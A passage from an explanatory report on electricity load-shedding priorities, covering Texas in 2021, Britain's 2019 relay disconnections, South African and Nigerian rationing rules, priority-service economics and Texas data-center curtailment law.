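| Flores and colleagues, Texas counties | Greater exposure to outages | No disparity |
| *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, census tracts | No significant difference in recovery time | No significant difference in recovery time |
| Skibell and Lee, Austin | High rates in two East Austin ZIP codes | No significant link citywide |

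The evidence is therefore stronger for a disparity by ethnicity than for one by income. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. More than 90% of Harris County residents lost power at some point, so differences there depend largely on how long the outages lasted, which a satellite that passes once a night records poorly. In Austin, some wealthy suburbs had outage rates of 89% to 100%, which helps explain why the citywide figures show no clear pattern by income.

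### Whether nearby hospitals explain the gap

Austin Energy said some areas lost power more often because they have no critical loads. Alison Silverstein, an independent energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that circuits without critical loads tend to have more low-income residents. If so, a rule that ignores income and ethnicity could still produce unequal outages.

The Austin figures support this only in part. Downtown kept its power at least partly because the utility could not easily switch off the network there. In some ZIP codes with hospitals, more than half of customers lost power.

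Shah and colleagues tested the explanation across the state. Having a hospital, police or fire station, or water treatment plant in a block group reduced the chance of an outage by about 16%, which is too little to account for the gap. Even if every predominantly white area had such a facility and no minority area did, giving the minority areas the same protection would have lowered their outage rate only from 33% to about 28%.

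But this test probably understates how much critical circuits matter, because feeders do not follow census boundaries. One block group may have several feeders, only one of which serves the hospital, and that feeder may continue into the next block group. The study also left out some protected sites, such as military bases, and lacked data on which circuits carried relays.

Geography also accounts for some of the disparity. The outages were concentrated in southern and eastern counties, where minority residents are a relatively large share of the population, and the estimated effect of ethnicity changed substantially when the researchers compared only areas within the same county. A utility's choices about which neighborhoods to cut off cannot explain differences between counties it does not serve.

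None of these studies shows that a utility deliberately cut power to minority neighborhoods, and none could have ruled it out. Ruling it out would require comparing each utility's critical and relay lists with a record of which feeders it cut and for how long. CenterPoint in Houston and CPS Energy in San Antonio declined to give Skibell and Lee neighborhood-level details. Oncor's chief executive told legislators that outages were about equally common in the historically Black south of Dallas and the historically white north, but the company had no breakdown by ZIP code.

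Past segregation helped shape the result in 2021, even if no one intended it then. In 1928 Austin's city council adopted a plan that created a "Negro District" east of downtown. Natasha Harper-Madison, who represented part of East Austin on the council in 2021, said that segregation was built into the city's infrastructure. A list that protects hospitals and public buildings leaves a neighborhood more exposed to outages if the city has put few of them there.

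### New rules for gas facilities and rotation

The Texas legislature responded with Senate Bill 3, which took effect on 8 June 2021. It required the Public Utility Commission and the Railroad Commission to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical, and it created a committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map yearly. Only facilities that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency can receive the status. This condition makes sense because a frozen well produces no gas even when it has power. The Railroad Commission had already revised its application form in March to include gas producers.

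Unlike protecting most critical customers, protecting gas facilities can reduce the shortage itself. But exempting every one of the many wells would leave less load for rotating outages. FERC and NERC therefore recommended further study of how to identify the sites whose loss would reduce the fuel supply to power plants. Texas legislators later sought load cuts from large new customers in Senate Bill 6 of 2025.

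At the federal level, FERC approved revised reliability standards in August 2021 that require generator owners to have cold weather plans from April 2023. The standards did not cover load shedding at gas sites, so the inquiry team recommended further mandatory standards by the winter of 2023–24. These would require utilities to identify critical gas facilities and protect them from manual and automatic load shedding. They would also stop grid operators from counting on cuts to those facilities through paid or voluntary programs.

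Other changes made rotation easier. By March 2022, ERCOT had revised its rules so that utilities could cut surplus relay circuits if they kept the required amount in reserve. FERC and NERC also recommended remote switches that divide large feeders into smaller parts, and asked utilities to consider using smart meters to choose cuts more precisely. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind the meters could handle only a couple of thousand shut-off requests a day in 2021, and that the crisis would have required millions.

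Senate Bill 3 also requires utilities to tell households how to apply for critical care status. Neither that status nor a place on the critical list guarantees power, and ice can still bring down the lines that serve designated customers. In the 2021 storm, the city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. NERC still expects operators to cut some critical loads if they have no other way to save the grid. Austin Energy's improvements after the storm included a plan to tell critical customers how important it is to arrange their own backup power (Austin Energy, 2022).

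## Great Britain on 9 August 2019: an order stored in automatic relays

Texas utilities switched off some relay circuits by hand in February 2021, but the relays never operated. In Great Britain, relays disconnected about 1.15 million customers on 9 August 2019, 76 seconds after a lightning strike. Local network companies had picked the circuits beforehand, so nobody in a control room chose who would lose power. The trigger frequencies dated from 2007.

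### From a lightning strike to the first cuts

Lightning hit a high-voltage line north of London at 4:52 p.m. Such strikes are routine, and equipment on the line cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. But the grid then lost about 1,500 MW of generation almost at once, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm reduced its output by 737 MW when its voltage controls became unstable, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant shut down, removing another 244 MW.

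The other 500 MW or so came from small generators on local networks. Many of these have a safety device that switches them off if their part of the network appears to have separated from the main grid. The fault and the rapid fall in frequency set off these devices, although no separation had occurred.

The system operator held enough backup power to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, roughly the largest single source on the grid that afternoon. The backup stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz after 25 seconds, and recovery began. About half a minute later, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down and removed another 210 MW. More small generators switched off as the frequency passed 49 hertz, and there was no backup left. At 48.8 hertz, the first relays opened their circuits.

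The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, the system operator, puts the cut at 931 MW, while Ofgem later put it at 892 MW. The frequency rose back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds and reached 50 hertz within five minutes. The last customers got their power back at 5:37 p.m., 45 minutes after the lightning strike.

### Nine stages, set in advance

The British scheme, Low Frequency Demand Disconnection, has nine stages. Its settings appear in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report by E3C, an emergencies committee of government, the regulator and industry.

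| Stage | Frequency (hertz) | England and Wales | Running total, England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | 20% | – | – |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% | 10% | – |
| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
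| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | 60% | – | – |

As with Lincoln's relays in Nebraska, the relays cut more demand as the frequency falls. If cutting the first 5% of demand does not stop the fall, the next relays cut another 5% at 48.75 hertz. In April 2007 the industry raised the lowest setting from 47.0 to 47.8 hertz, because the last stages might otherwise have acted too late in an extreme event.

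The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the transmission network, sets the frequencies and percentages. The 14 distribution network operators, which run the local networks, choose the circuits. They must spread each stage as evenly as is practical across the substations that link them to the transmission network. The layout of the network determines much of the rest. Ofgem found that the companies took significantly different approaches where they had a choice, and that some gave more thought than others to how an outage would affect each area.

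No rule required the network operators to spare hospitals or airports. Ofgem thought sparing them in every case would be difficult, because the relays cannot single out one site. It expected essential services to maintain their own backup supplies for such rare and short outages.

A customer's risk of losing power therefore depends heavily on the stage assigned to the local circuit. First-stage customers lose power every time the scheme operates, unless the company reassigns their circuits, while ninth-stage customers lose it only when the grid is close to collapse. About 40% of demand in England and Wales is outside the scheme.

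### Relays that did not follow the plan

The first stage should have cut 5% of demand, but the companies cut only about 4%. E3C notes that the 5% target is a share of peak winter demand, which is higher than demand in August. That would explain why the relays cut fewer megawatts than planned, but it would explain the lower percentage only if demand drops more in summer on the first-stage circuits than elsewhere. Ofgem's main explanation is that some relays did not operate because the frequency was very slightly too high to trigger them, within the margin of error the Grid Code allows.

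In southern Scotland, a network company cut 22 MW when the frequency reached 48.8 hertz because someone had entered the wrong setting. Its first stage should not have operated until 48.5 hertz. The error cut power to more than 23,000 customers.

Two companies owned by UK Power Networks, serving eastern and southeastern England, had configured their control systems in a way that reconnected customers without the system operator's instruction. According to National Grid ESO's figures, the last customers in the eastern area got power back at 4:56 p.m., a minute before the frequency returned to 50 hertz. Adding demand that early could have endangered the recovery, and the two companies agreed to pay £1.5 million.

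### Small generators on the disconnected circuits

The relays cut 892 MW of demand from the local networks, but demand on the transmission network fell by only 350 MW. About 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment. E3C thinks the relays most likely disconnected these generators along with the customers on their circuits, though it warns that the figure comes from a simulation and is uncertain.

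Suppose the customers on a circuit use 10 MW and solar panels on the same circuit produce 6 MW. The grid supplies the other 4 MW, so opening the breaker reduces demand on the grid by only 4 MW, while the customers lose all 10 MW. The ratio in Britain on 9 August was about the same. If the panels were producing 12 MW, the circuit would be sending 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it would make the shortage worse.

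Some of the generators that the relays disconnected were under contract to supply backup power, so the system operator lost part of the reserve it needed for the recovery.

A company could put circuits with few generators in the first stage, but the best choice changes with the weather and the time of day. Disconnecting a circuit with many solar panels gives full relief on a winter evening and perhaps none on a sunny afternoon. Most companies also recorded generation only every half hour, and Ofgem could not establish from their data which generators had stopped, where or why.

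### Essential services: relay cuts and equipment failures

The relays cut off power to some essential services, while others stopped working because their equipment reacted badly to the disturbance.

| Service | Cut off by the relays | Affected through their own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two; backup generators started | Two; backup supplies started |
| Airports | Newcastle, for 18 minutes; backup worked | One other; an internal fault disrupted services such as check-in for about 50 minutes |
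| Water | One treatment works | One treatment works |
| Rail | Power for the Wirral line near Liverpool, three London stations and two signaling sites | About 60 trains in and around London |
| Industry | None reported | An oil refinery and a chemical plant |

The relays cut supply to some water pumping stations, and the stations' backup power then failed to start automatically. About 3,000 customers had low water pressure as a result.

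The trains caused the most disruption. Two classes of train shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their specification called for them to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 hertz. They shut down before any relay had operated, and the overhead lines stayed live throughout. According to National Grid ESO, drivers could restart about half of the trains, but the rest had to wait for a technician with a laptop. Rail companies canceled 371 services and cut short or partly canceled another 220.

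A longer list of protected circuits would have helped the Wirral line and the pumping stations, but not these passengers or the refinery, which took several weeks to resume full operation.

### The published order for long shortages

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) gives Britain a separate disconnection order for shortages that last days or weeks. Each distribution company divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks, each about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in turn for three hours at a time. In a milder shortage, the companies work through the blocks alphabetically, and the next emergency begins with the block after the last one cut. This spreads disconnections among customers from one emergency to the next, which fixed relay settings cannot do.

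Customers can find out their place in advance. National Grid, which runs local networks, publishes a dataset called *Rota Load Disconnection* that gives the block letter for each postcode. The letter V marks sites that are on the protected list or share a circuit with a protected site.

The protected list has four tiers:

- **Tier 0** covers energy infrastructure that the power system needs, such as gas compressor stations.
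- **Tier 1** covers sites where an outage would soon put lives at risk, chiefly major hospitals.
- **Tier 2** covers other essential services, including water works, prisons, major airports and data centers that essential services depend on.
- **Tier 3** covers continuous industrial processes that repeated outages would badly damage.

Most applicants must show that standby generation is impossible or would not be enough. They also normally need either their own feeder or a circuit on which few neighbors would keep their power as a result, a condition that California does not set for hospitals. A British site that does not qualify can pay for a separate feeder, and in exceptional cases the government can order the company to list it. Households do not qualify, and National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* states that even those on its register of vulnerable households would be disconnected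 in turn.

The code also requires companies to confirm every two years that each site on the list still qualifies, remove sites that do not reply, and send the list to the government every year.

But the code does not apply to sudden shortages. Newcastle Airport asked for protected status three days after the outage and received it. That status does not require the local network company to take the airport's circuit off the relays, although the company started reviewing its relay circuits.

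### Changes since 2019

The generators changed fastest. Hornsea 1 received a software update on 10 August, and the owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million. An industry program begun in 2019 kept adjusting the safety devices on small generators so they would stay connected through a disturbance.

Since 2021 the system operator has also published a regular report that compares the cost of holding more backup with the risk of a large fall in frequency. E3C had asked for this comparison because customers pay for the backup, which cost more than £270 million in 2018–19.

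Other reforms dealt with manual cuts. According to a rule-change proposal published by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which replaced National Grid ESO in 2024, cuts of between 20% and 40% had to be made too fast for companies to use the emergency code's blocks. Companies therefore could not protect critical sites, even where the network allowed it. Utility Week reported that Ofgem approved a change to bring the rules for these cuts into line with the emergency code.

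A second reform introduced the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, which lets companies use rotating blocks and the protected list in shorter emergencies without waiting for ministers to invoke special powers. It is meant to keep any customer from losing power repeatedly or for too long. The protocol entered the network rules on 13 August 2026, according to Ofgem's *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes*. It needs at least eight hours' warning, so it could not have been used on 9 August 2019, when there were 76 seconds.

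Reform of the relays has been harder to trace. In January 2020 Ofgem and E3C called for a fundamental review of the scheme, including guidance on essential sites and ways to target cuts more precisely. Electricity North West's *ENWL027* describes one distribution company's work on a more selective method between June 2021 and January 2023.

Six years after the call for a review, Ofgem had Bell, an engineer at the University of Strathclyde, examine the operator's plans for controlling frequency. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) still questioned whether the relay scheme was fit to prevent a collapse. The operator wanted to run the grid with less inertia, which would save an estimated £96 million a year but make the frequency fall faster after a fault. Bell broadly agreed that it could do this without unduly increasing risk. But he asked the operator to publish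 the latest relay review's findings, the changes it recommended and whether anyone had made them. He also wanted the industry to update that review during 2026.

### Who checks an order that is rarely used

The relays' settings were 12 years old when they operated in 2019. Small generators had since spread across the local networks, and by 2018 their recorded capacity was about 25,000 MW. Disconnecting a circuit that once relieved the grid of nearly its full demand could by then provide much less relief, even with the same relay and customer list.

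Such problems do not show up in ordinary operation. E3C counts only one earlier loss of generation on this scale in 25 years, in May 2008. The wrong setting in Scotland caused no outage until the frequency fell far enough to trigger it. Some small generators also appear to have kept settings that rule changes in 2010 and 2014 should have removed. Most of these generators need no license, so Ofgem had little direct authority over them.

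Responsibility for the relays is also divided. The Grid Code sets the percentages, the distribution companies choose the circuits, and the system operator relies on the result. The protected list has a fixed date for its next check, but the relay scheme has been reviewed only when someone decided to start a review. A learned controller could likewise go wrong if it was trained on an outdated model of the grid.

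Someone has to check both which hospitals are on each relay circuit and how much disconnecting that circuit would relieve the grid at different hours and seasons. As of January 2026, Bell was still recommending that the operator obtain reliable data on the small generators behind every substation that feeds a local network, and reliable real-time readings or estimates of the power flowing through each substation.

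## South Africa and Nigeria: supply order set by industrial contracts and tariffs

Britain and California mostly choose which customers to protect based on the services those customers provide. In South Africa, a mine or factory can stay connected during load shedding if it has agreed to use less power. In Nigeria, the price a customer pays depends on how many hours of power the distribution company has promised each day. Both countries have had shortages lasting years, so these arrangements have affected daily life as well as emergencies.

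### South Africa's sixteen stages

Eskom, the state-owned company that generates most of South Africa's electricity, carried out national load shedding in 2008, and a national code followed in 2010. The code's first edition stopped at Stage 4, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa now has 16 stages of load shedding*. The third edition, *NRS 048-9* (2024), from the national energy regulator NERSA, goes up to Stage 16. Eskom and the municipal distributors must comply with it, according to Engineering News' *Nersa approves revised NRS electricity loadshedding code of practice*.

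Each stage adds about 5% of demand to the cuts. A utility divides the load it can cut into 16 blocks and keeps one block off per stage, so four are off at any time during Stage 4. Each block is normally off for two hours. When power returns after that long, all the electric water heaters start together, and demand on an urban circuit can reach 180% of its usual level. Most control rooms can switch only four blocks off and four back on at each change, so above Stage 4 utilities may leave each block off for longer.

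Municipalities that distribute electricity can run their own load-shedding schedules if they are fast enough. With an hour's notice, a municipality must be able to cut at least 80% of the required amount within 15 minutes and restore 80% of that load in under 30 minutes. If it can't, Eskom switches off the supply points that feed the municipality, which then has to rewrite its schedule around Eskom's times.

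South African law forbids utilities to discriminate between customers except for objective reasons that the regulator accepts. The code applies this rule to the amount and timing of load shedding. The default schedule moves each block through every part of the day and week, so that no neighborhood always loses power at dinnertime. Financial loss alone does not entitle a customer to an exemption. The drafters considered using economic impact to set the order of cuts, but left this out of the 2024 edition because it would need advanced meters, legal agreements and more research.

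### How large customers stay connected

A large customer can leave the rotation through load curtailment, an agreement it must make before an emergency to cut its demand by a set percentage when the system operator tells it to. The table compares rotation with curtailment. The hours are based on the assumption of 16 equal blocks, which matches the figures for Stages 8 and 16 in Polity's *Stage 16 loadshedding code seeks to reduce human error* (2024).

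| Stage | Customers in the rotation: hours off in every 32 | Share of time off | Curtailment customers: cut in normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.25% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 18.75% | 15% |
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 12 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 16 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 20 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 16 | 32 | 100% | Down to essential load |

From Stage 4, a curtailment customer may instead cut straight to its essential load, the minimum it needs to avoid danger to people, the environment or its equipment. This is typically less than 20% of the site's normal use.

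From Stage 2 to Stage 10 in the table, the curtailment percentage is four-fifths of the share of time other customers are without power. The two differ because the system operator counts on 5% per stage, while utilities cut blocks of 6.25% to leave a margin. This gap probably overstates the factory's advantage in energy, since households make up some of their lost use when the power returns, for instance by reheating water. At Stage 1, the factory gives up more than the household does.

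The main benefit of curtailment is that the customer chooses what to shut down. A mine can stop its crushers and keep its ventilation running, while a household in the rotation loses all its power. In exchange, the mine must hold its reduction throughout the emergency, which can last days, although the operator may let it return to normal overnight.

The previous edition, *NRS 048-9* (2019), sets out who qualifies. A customer must be able to make a measurable reduction within two hours, and Eskom does not pay for it. The customer should normally account for more than 80% of the load on its feeder or offer an equivalent reduction. The utility can switch off a customer that fails to make the reduction and return it to the rotation. A residential estate can take part if it meets the conditions, but a single house on a shared feeder has no practical way to do so.

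Customers that sell load reductions to the operator get a smaller advantage. Under the 2019 rules, they could be exempt from the first two stages if the reductions were at least 25% of their average load and they were available to make them at least 150 times a year.

Large users also helped write the code. The working group for the 2024 edition included Sasol, a fuel and chemicals company, and the Energy Intensive User Group, though only Eskom and the municipalities had voting members. The group's published list includes no hospital, school or household consumer group. One change in that edition favored curtailment customers, who previously had to cut to essential load beyond Stage 4 and can now keep half their normal demand up to Stage 10.

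The 2019 edition of the code listed critical loads, but often did not exempt them from the rotating outages. Refineries, fuel pipelines and coal mines that supply power stations were exempt. Hospitals, clinics, schools and police stations were generally included, and police stations were expected to have adequate backup. The Texas outages had shown why the fuel supply needs protection, but they were not a reason to include hospitals in the rotation. The courts took up that issue in 2023.

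### The case over hospitals, schools and police stations

On 5 May 2023, in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd*, the North Gauteng High Court gave the Minister of Public Enterprises 60 days to take all reasonable steps to prevent load shedding from interrupting supply to public health facilities, public schools and police stations. The United Democratic Movement, an opposition party, brought the case with 18 other applicants, including trade unions, two senior hospital doctors and another party, ActionSA. The order was narrower than their first request, which also sought uninterrupted power for water suppliers, phone networks and small shops selling perishable food.

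The court relied on the rights to healthcare, basic education and security of the person, which depend on electricity. South Africa's constitution does not mention a right to electricity itself. The Mail & Guardian reported from the judgment that hospitals with generators were paying for fuel out of budgets meant for medicines and salaries, while police stations and schools "simply close or shut down during load-shedding." Some pupils also missed their only guaranteed meal of the day when their school closed.

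The minister and the president sought leave to appeal, which suspended the order. In September 2023 most of the applicants withdrew the rest of their case, and the order lapsed. The North Gauteng High Court revived it on 1 December in a related case brought by the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party. This time the court directed the order at the Minister of Electricity, a post created that March, and set a deadline of 31 January 2024. The court also declared that the failures behind the shortage, including delayed power stations and corruption, had breached constitutional rights.

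Eskom objected that exemption was technically impossible. It told Daniels (2024, *Eskom on why it cannot exempt key institutions from load shedding*) that the sites were embedded in the network, meaning they shared circuits with other customers, as many essential customers do in California. South Africa has more than 20,000 public schools, so exempting every feeder that serves one could leave few customers to share the cuts.

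But the government's own evidence showed that many hospitals could be exempted. The health department had identified 213 hospitals to exclude from load shedding. It had already exempted 76, and work was under way on another 46, which would bring the share to 57%. Eskom's objection is therefore much stronger for small clinics and schools than for large hospitals, which are more likely to have their own feeder or to justify the cost of one.

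The order also did not require Eskom to exempt any feeder, because generators, batteries or solar panels at the site could provide the "sufficient supply or generation" it called for. The minister put the cost of solar panels and batteries for the other 137 hospitals at 10.1 billion rand, against running costs, mostly for diesel, of 3.3 billion rand a year. If both figures cover the same hospitals, the equipment would pay for itself in about three years. But a minister could hardly finish installing it in the two months the court allowed.

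In May 2024 the North Gauteng High Court refused the government and Eskom leave to appeal, and stressed that it had left the choice of means to the minister. According to Beaumont's October 2024 party statement, *ActionSA Will Fight Any Eskom Litigation That Overturns Landmark Loadshedding Judgement*, the Supreme Court of Appeal then refused the government leave but granted it to Eskom. Eskom could therefore still appeal, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order until the court decides.

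The dispute has since become less pressing, although the code still contains the 16 stages for use in any future shortage. In 2026 Nova News' *Supreme Court orders Eskom to disclose coal and diesel contracts to AfriForum* noted that Eskom had gone 350 consecutive days without load shedding.

### Cutting areas with high losses or unpaid debts

Eskom has continued to make deliberate cuts since national load shedding ended. It switches off neighborhoods where illegal connections and bypassed meters overload the local transformers, usually during the morning and evening peaks. Eskom calls this "load reduction", a term that the national code uses more broadly for any deliberate cut in demand. Because the overload is local, these cuts can continue even when the country has plenty of generation.

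Eskom argues that the cuts protect transformers, which can fail when overloaded and leave the whole area without power for days or longer. But the cuts affect everyone on the circuit, including households that pay their bills. They fall mostly on townships and poor rural areas, where unpaid use is most common. Households there lose power when they most need it to cook, and the cuts do not rotate to other neighborhoods.

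In 2025 Eskom counted about 1.7 million customers on 971 feeders subject to load reduction. It planned to end the practice by 2027, largely by installing smart meters that can limit how much power a household draws.

Eskom has also cut power over unpaid municipal debt. It sells power in bulk to municipalities, and many of them owe it money. To pressure them, it interrupted supply to whole towns, including residents who had paid their municipality. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against Eskom in December 2020, according to *Watershed judgment on Eskom and municipal debt points the way* by Sakeliga, a business group that took part in the case.

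A later case concerned Eskom's limits on the power it would deliver to two municipalities. The Constitutional Court's *Case CCT291/21* summarizes the High Court's reasoning that Eskom stood to lose money, while the residents faced irreparable harm and had no other supplier. The High Court ordered Eskom to restore the earlier level of supply until a court had reviewed the limits. The Constitutional Court dismissed Eskom's appeal in *Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd v Vaal River Development Association and Others*.

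These rulings distinguish a customer's own payment record from the municipality's. Load reduction does not, because a breaker cuts power to every house on a feeder, including those whose bills are paid.

### Nigeria's guaranteed hours

Nigeria's grid typically delivers 4,000 to 5,000 megawatts to a country of more than 200 million people, so its distribution companies ration power every day. Since late 2020 they have rationed it under a service-based tariff, which sorts feeders into five bands by the minimum hours of supply the companies commit to.

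| Band | Minimum supply per day |
|---|---|
| A | 20 hours |
| B | 16 hours |
| C | 12 hours |
| D | 8 hours |
| E | 4 hours |

In April 2024 the Nigerian Electricity Regulatory Commission raised the price for Band A, the customers with the best supply, from about 68 naira per kilowatt-hour to 225, and left the other bands' prices frozen. The government wanted to stop subsidizing Band A customers. The commission lowered their price to about 207 naira the next month and set it at 209.5 in July. Prices can now also differ between states, because a 2023 law lets states regulate their own electricity markets. Enugu's regulator cut its Band A price to about 160 naira in 2025.

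The increase gave distribution companies a strong reason to send scarce power to Band A, where each kilowatt-hour earned them about three times as much as before. The other bands also have guarantees, but a company loses far less revenue when it falls short on a Band D feeder than on a Band A feeder.

Band A customers have some protection if they get less than 20 hours of power a day. When a company misses that level for two days in a row, it must publish an explanation the next morning and notify the customers affected. After seven consecutive days below it, the feeder drops to the band that matches its actual supply, and its customers pay that band's price. Under the regulator's rules, customers are also due compensation as electricity credit.

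When the regulator announced the increase, it said it was reducing the number of Band A feeders from about 800 to fewer than 500 because many had not received the promised hours. Within days it fined Abuja's distribution company 200 million naira for charging customers in other bands the Band A price, and ordered it to reimburse them. Customers can easily check an hourly guarantee by noting when the lights go out. But moving them to a lower band reduces their bills without restoring the missing hours.

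The regulator put Band A at about 15% of customers and 40% of electricity consumption, so the average Band A customer uses nearly four times as much as the average customer in other bands. Part of the gap comes from factories and offices, and part from the tariff itself, because people with 20 hours of supply can use more than people with eight. Band A feeders serve some of the country's wealthiest districts, such as Ikoyi in Lagos and Maitama in Abuja, but consumption figures alone do not show how many poorer households share those feeders.

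As in South Africa, the feeder limits individual choice, so a Nigerian household cannot pick its band. A poor family on a Band A feeder must pay the higher price or use less, and a family on a Band E feeder cannot buy 20 hours of power a day from the grid even if it is willing to pay. For more reliable power, many Nigerians in the lower bands run petrol or diesel generators, which generally cost more per kilowatt-hour than the grid.

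### The economic case for selling reliability

Economists have long argued that customers should be able to choose their place in the order. Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson set out the theory in *Priority Service* (1987). A utility offers contracts with different priorities and charges, and in a shortage it serves customers in order of priority. Customers who would suffer most from an outage pay more for a high priority, while those who can easily wait pay less for a lower one. The utility does not need to know anyone's losses beforehand, because customers reveal them through their choices. These choices also indicate how much people would pay for new power plants that made shortages rarer.

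Suppose three customers each want one kilowatt-hour every hour. Over 100 hours, the supply covers all three for 80 hours, two of them for 10 hours and only one for the last 10. If the utility rotates the outages, each customer gets power for 90 hours. If it sells priority, the first customer gets 100 hours, the second 90 and the third 80.

| Customer | Value per kilowatt-hour | Value with rotation | Value with priority | Priority charge | Gain after equal refund |
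|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $10 | $900 | $1,000 | $80 | $53 |
| Shop | $4 | $360 | $360 | $20 | $13 |
| Household | $1 | $90 | $80 | $0 | $23 |

At these charges, the priority shown is each customer's best choice. Buying the top priority would gain the household electricity worth $20 but cost it $80, while the factory gains $200 for the same charge. Priority service raises the total value from $1,350 to $1,440 with no extra generation. If the utility returns the $100 it collects in equal shares, all three customers are better off than under rotation.

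Chao and Wilson also found that a few priority classes capture most of the possible gain, so the utility does not need a separate price for every customer. By this standard, Nigeria's five bands would be enough. But the theory depends on customers choosing their own class, and in Nigeria the distribution company and the regulator assign a band to each feeder. A Band A customer's bill therefore does not show that the customer values 20 hours of power at that price.

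### When willingness to pay understates harm

The values in the example are what each customer would pay, so they depend partly on income, as survey estimates of the value of lost load do. If the household keeps insulin in the refrigerator, losing power may harm it as much as the factory, but the utility would still cut off the household first.

Priority service produces a gain of $90 in this example by moving 10 hours of power from the household, where they are worth $10, to the factory, where they are worth $100. If the harm to the household were actually $10 per kilowatt-hour, the gain would vanish, and if it were higher, rotation would do less harm than priority service. The case for selling priority therefore depends on how much of the difference in payment reflects need and how much reflects income. Income matters little between a chemical plant and a warehouse, but it may account for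 most of the difference between a rich household and a poor one.

Supporters of priority service reply that governments can correct for income separately, for example by giving poor households money and letting them decide. The refund in the example does this, and a household might reasonably prefer $33 to 20 more hours of power. But an equal payment to everyone does little for the household with the insulin, which would need $80 for the top priority. A utility could give such households a high priority for free if someone identifies them and the equipment can keep them connected individually. It is also debatable whether a poor household that accepts a discount has freely agreed to be cut first.

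Nigeria's frozen prices make electricity cheaper for customers in the lower bands but do not give them more hours of supply. A household with four hours of supply a day benefits from the subsidy only during those hours.

With a guaranteed minimum, the utility would supply everyone with enough for lights, a phone and perhaps a small refrigerator, and would sell priority only for use above that level. If the three customers in the example were each guaranteed 0.2 kilowatt-hours, the guarantees would take up 0.6 of the one kilowatt-hour available in the worst hours. The factory would get its own 0.2 and the remaining 0.4, so it could no longer buy complete reliability. It should then pay less for its priority, which would leave less money to refund.

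Such a guarantee also requires equipment that can limit each customer's use. South Africa's code already allows utilities to limit households' electricity use through smart meters instead of cutting them off, so that they can keep lights, computers and internet routers running. The 2019 edition of *NRS 048-9* estimated that smart meters and load-limiting relays across the country's residential networks could reduce peak demand by more than 5,000 megawatts, about as much as five stages of load shedding. Five years later, NERSA still listed the country's small number of smart meters among the limits on what the code could do.

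## Texas, the Southwest Power Pool and federal orders: large new loads cut first

In South Africa, a mine or factory can improve its place in the priority order by agreeing to curtail its power use. Regulators in much of the United States now set a data center's place in its grid connection terms, before it draws any power. Developers accept these terms because they want to connect quickly, and new lines and power plants take years to build. Not all of the terms require the data center to be cut before households, and a federal emergency order can override them.

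### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, applies its main curtailment duty to customers of any size that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025. Before such a customer connects, its utility must install any equipment needed to curtail the customer during firm load shedding. The duty does not apply to industrial customers with critical-load status or to gas facilities designated as critical, a status that Senate Bill 3 created.

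This duty makes data centers available for cuts at the third level of an ERCOT emergency, when utilities are also disconnecting households, so it does not put data centers first. But it closes a gap, because a load-shedding plan made up of feeders does not reach even a very large customer on the transmission network. Cutting one 260-megawatt (MW) data center could spare about 65,000 homes, at ERCOT's figure of 250 homes per megawatt.

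A second duty can take effect earlier. It covers customers with new or expanded sites of more than 75 MW, a threshold that the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower. They must tell their utility about any backup generators that cannot export to the grid and can supply at least half of the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used all its market services except those that respond to frequency, it can have the utility order the customer to run those generators or cut demand.

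The law also requires ERCOT to buy demand reductions from customers of at least 75 MW before an expected emergency. These customers get at least 24 hours' notice and must keep their demand reduced until the emergency ends or they can safely resume normal use. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, so ERCOT does not pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

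The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted its connection standards for large loads on 18 September 2026. It dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). In an earlier presentation, the commission had assigned the backup-generation duty to the same set of rules (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025).

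On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its first group study of large loads. DiGangi puts the connection queue at 474,000 MW, nearly seven times ERCOT's peak demand in February 2021. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The audit gathers information about funding, water and power supply, and does not change the curtailment duties.

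### The first Texas case beside a power plant

Texas has stricter terms for a data center that draws power directly from an existing power plant, behind the plant's meter. The data center must be able to shut down completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT. It is not paid for shutting down and cannot join ERCOT's paid programs for reducing demand.

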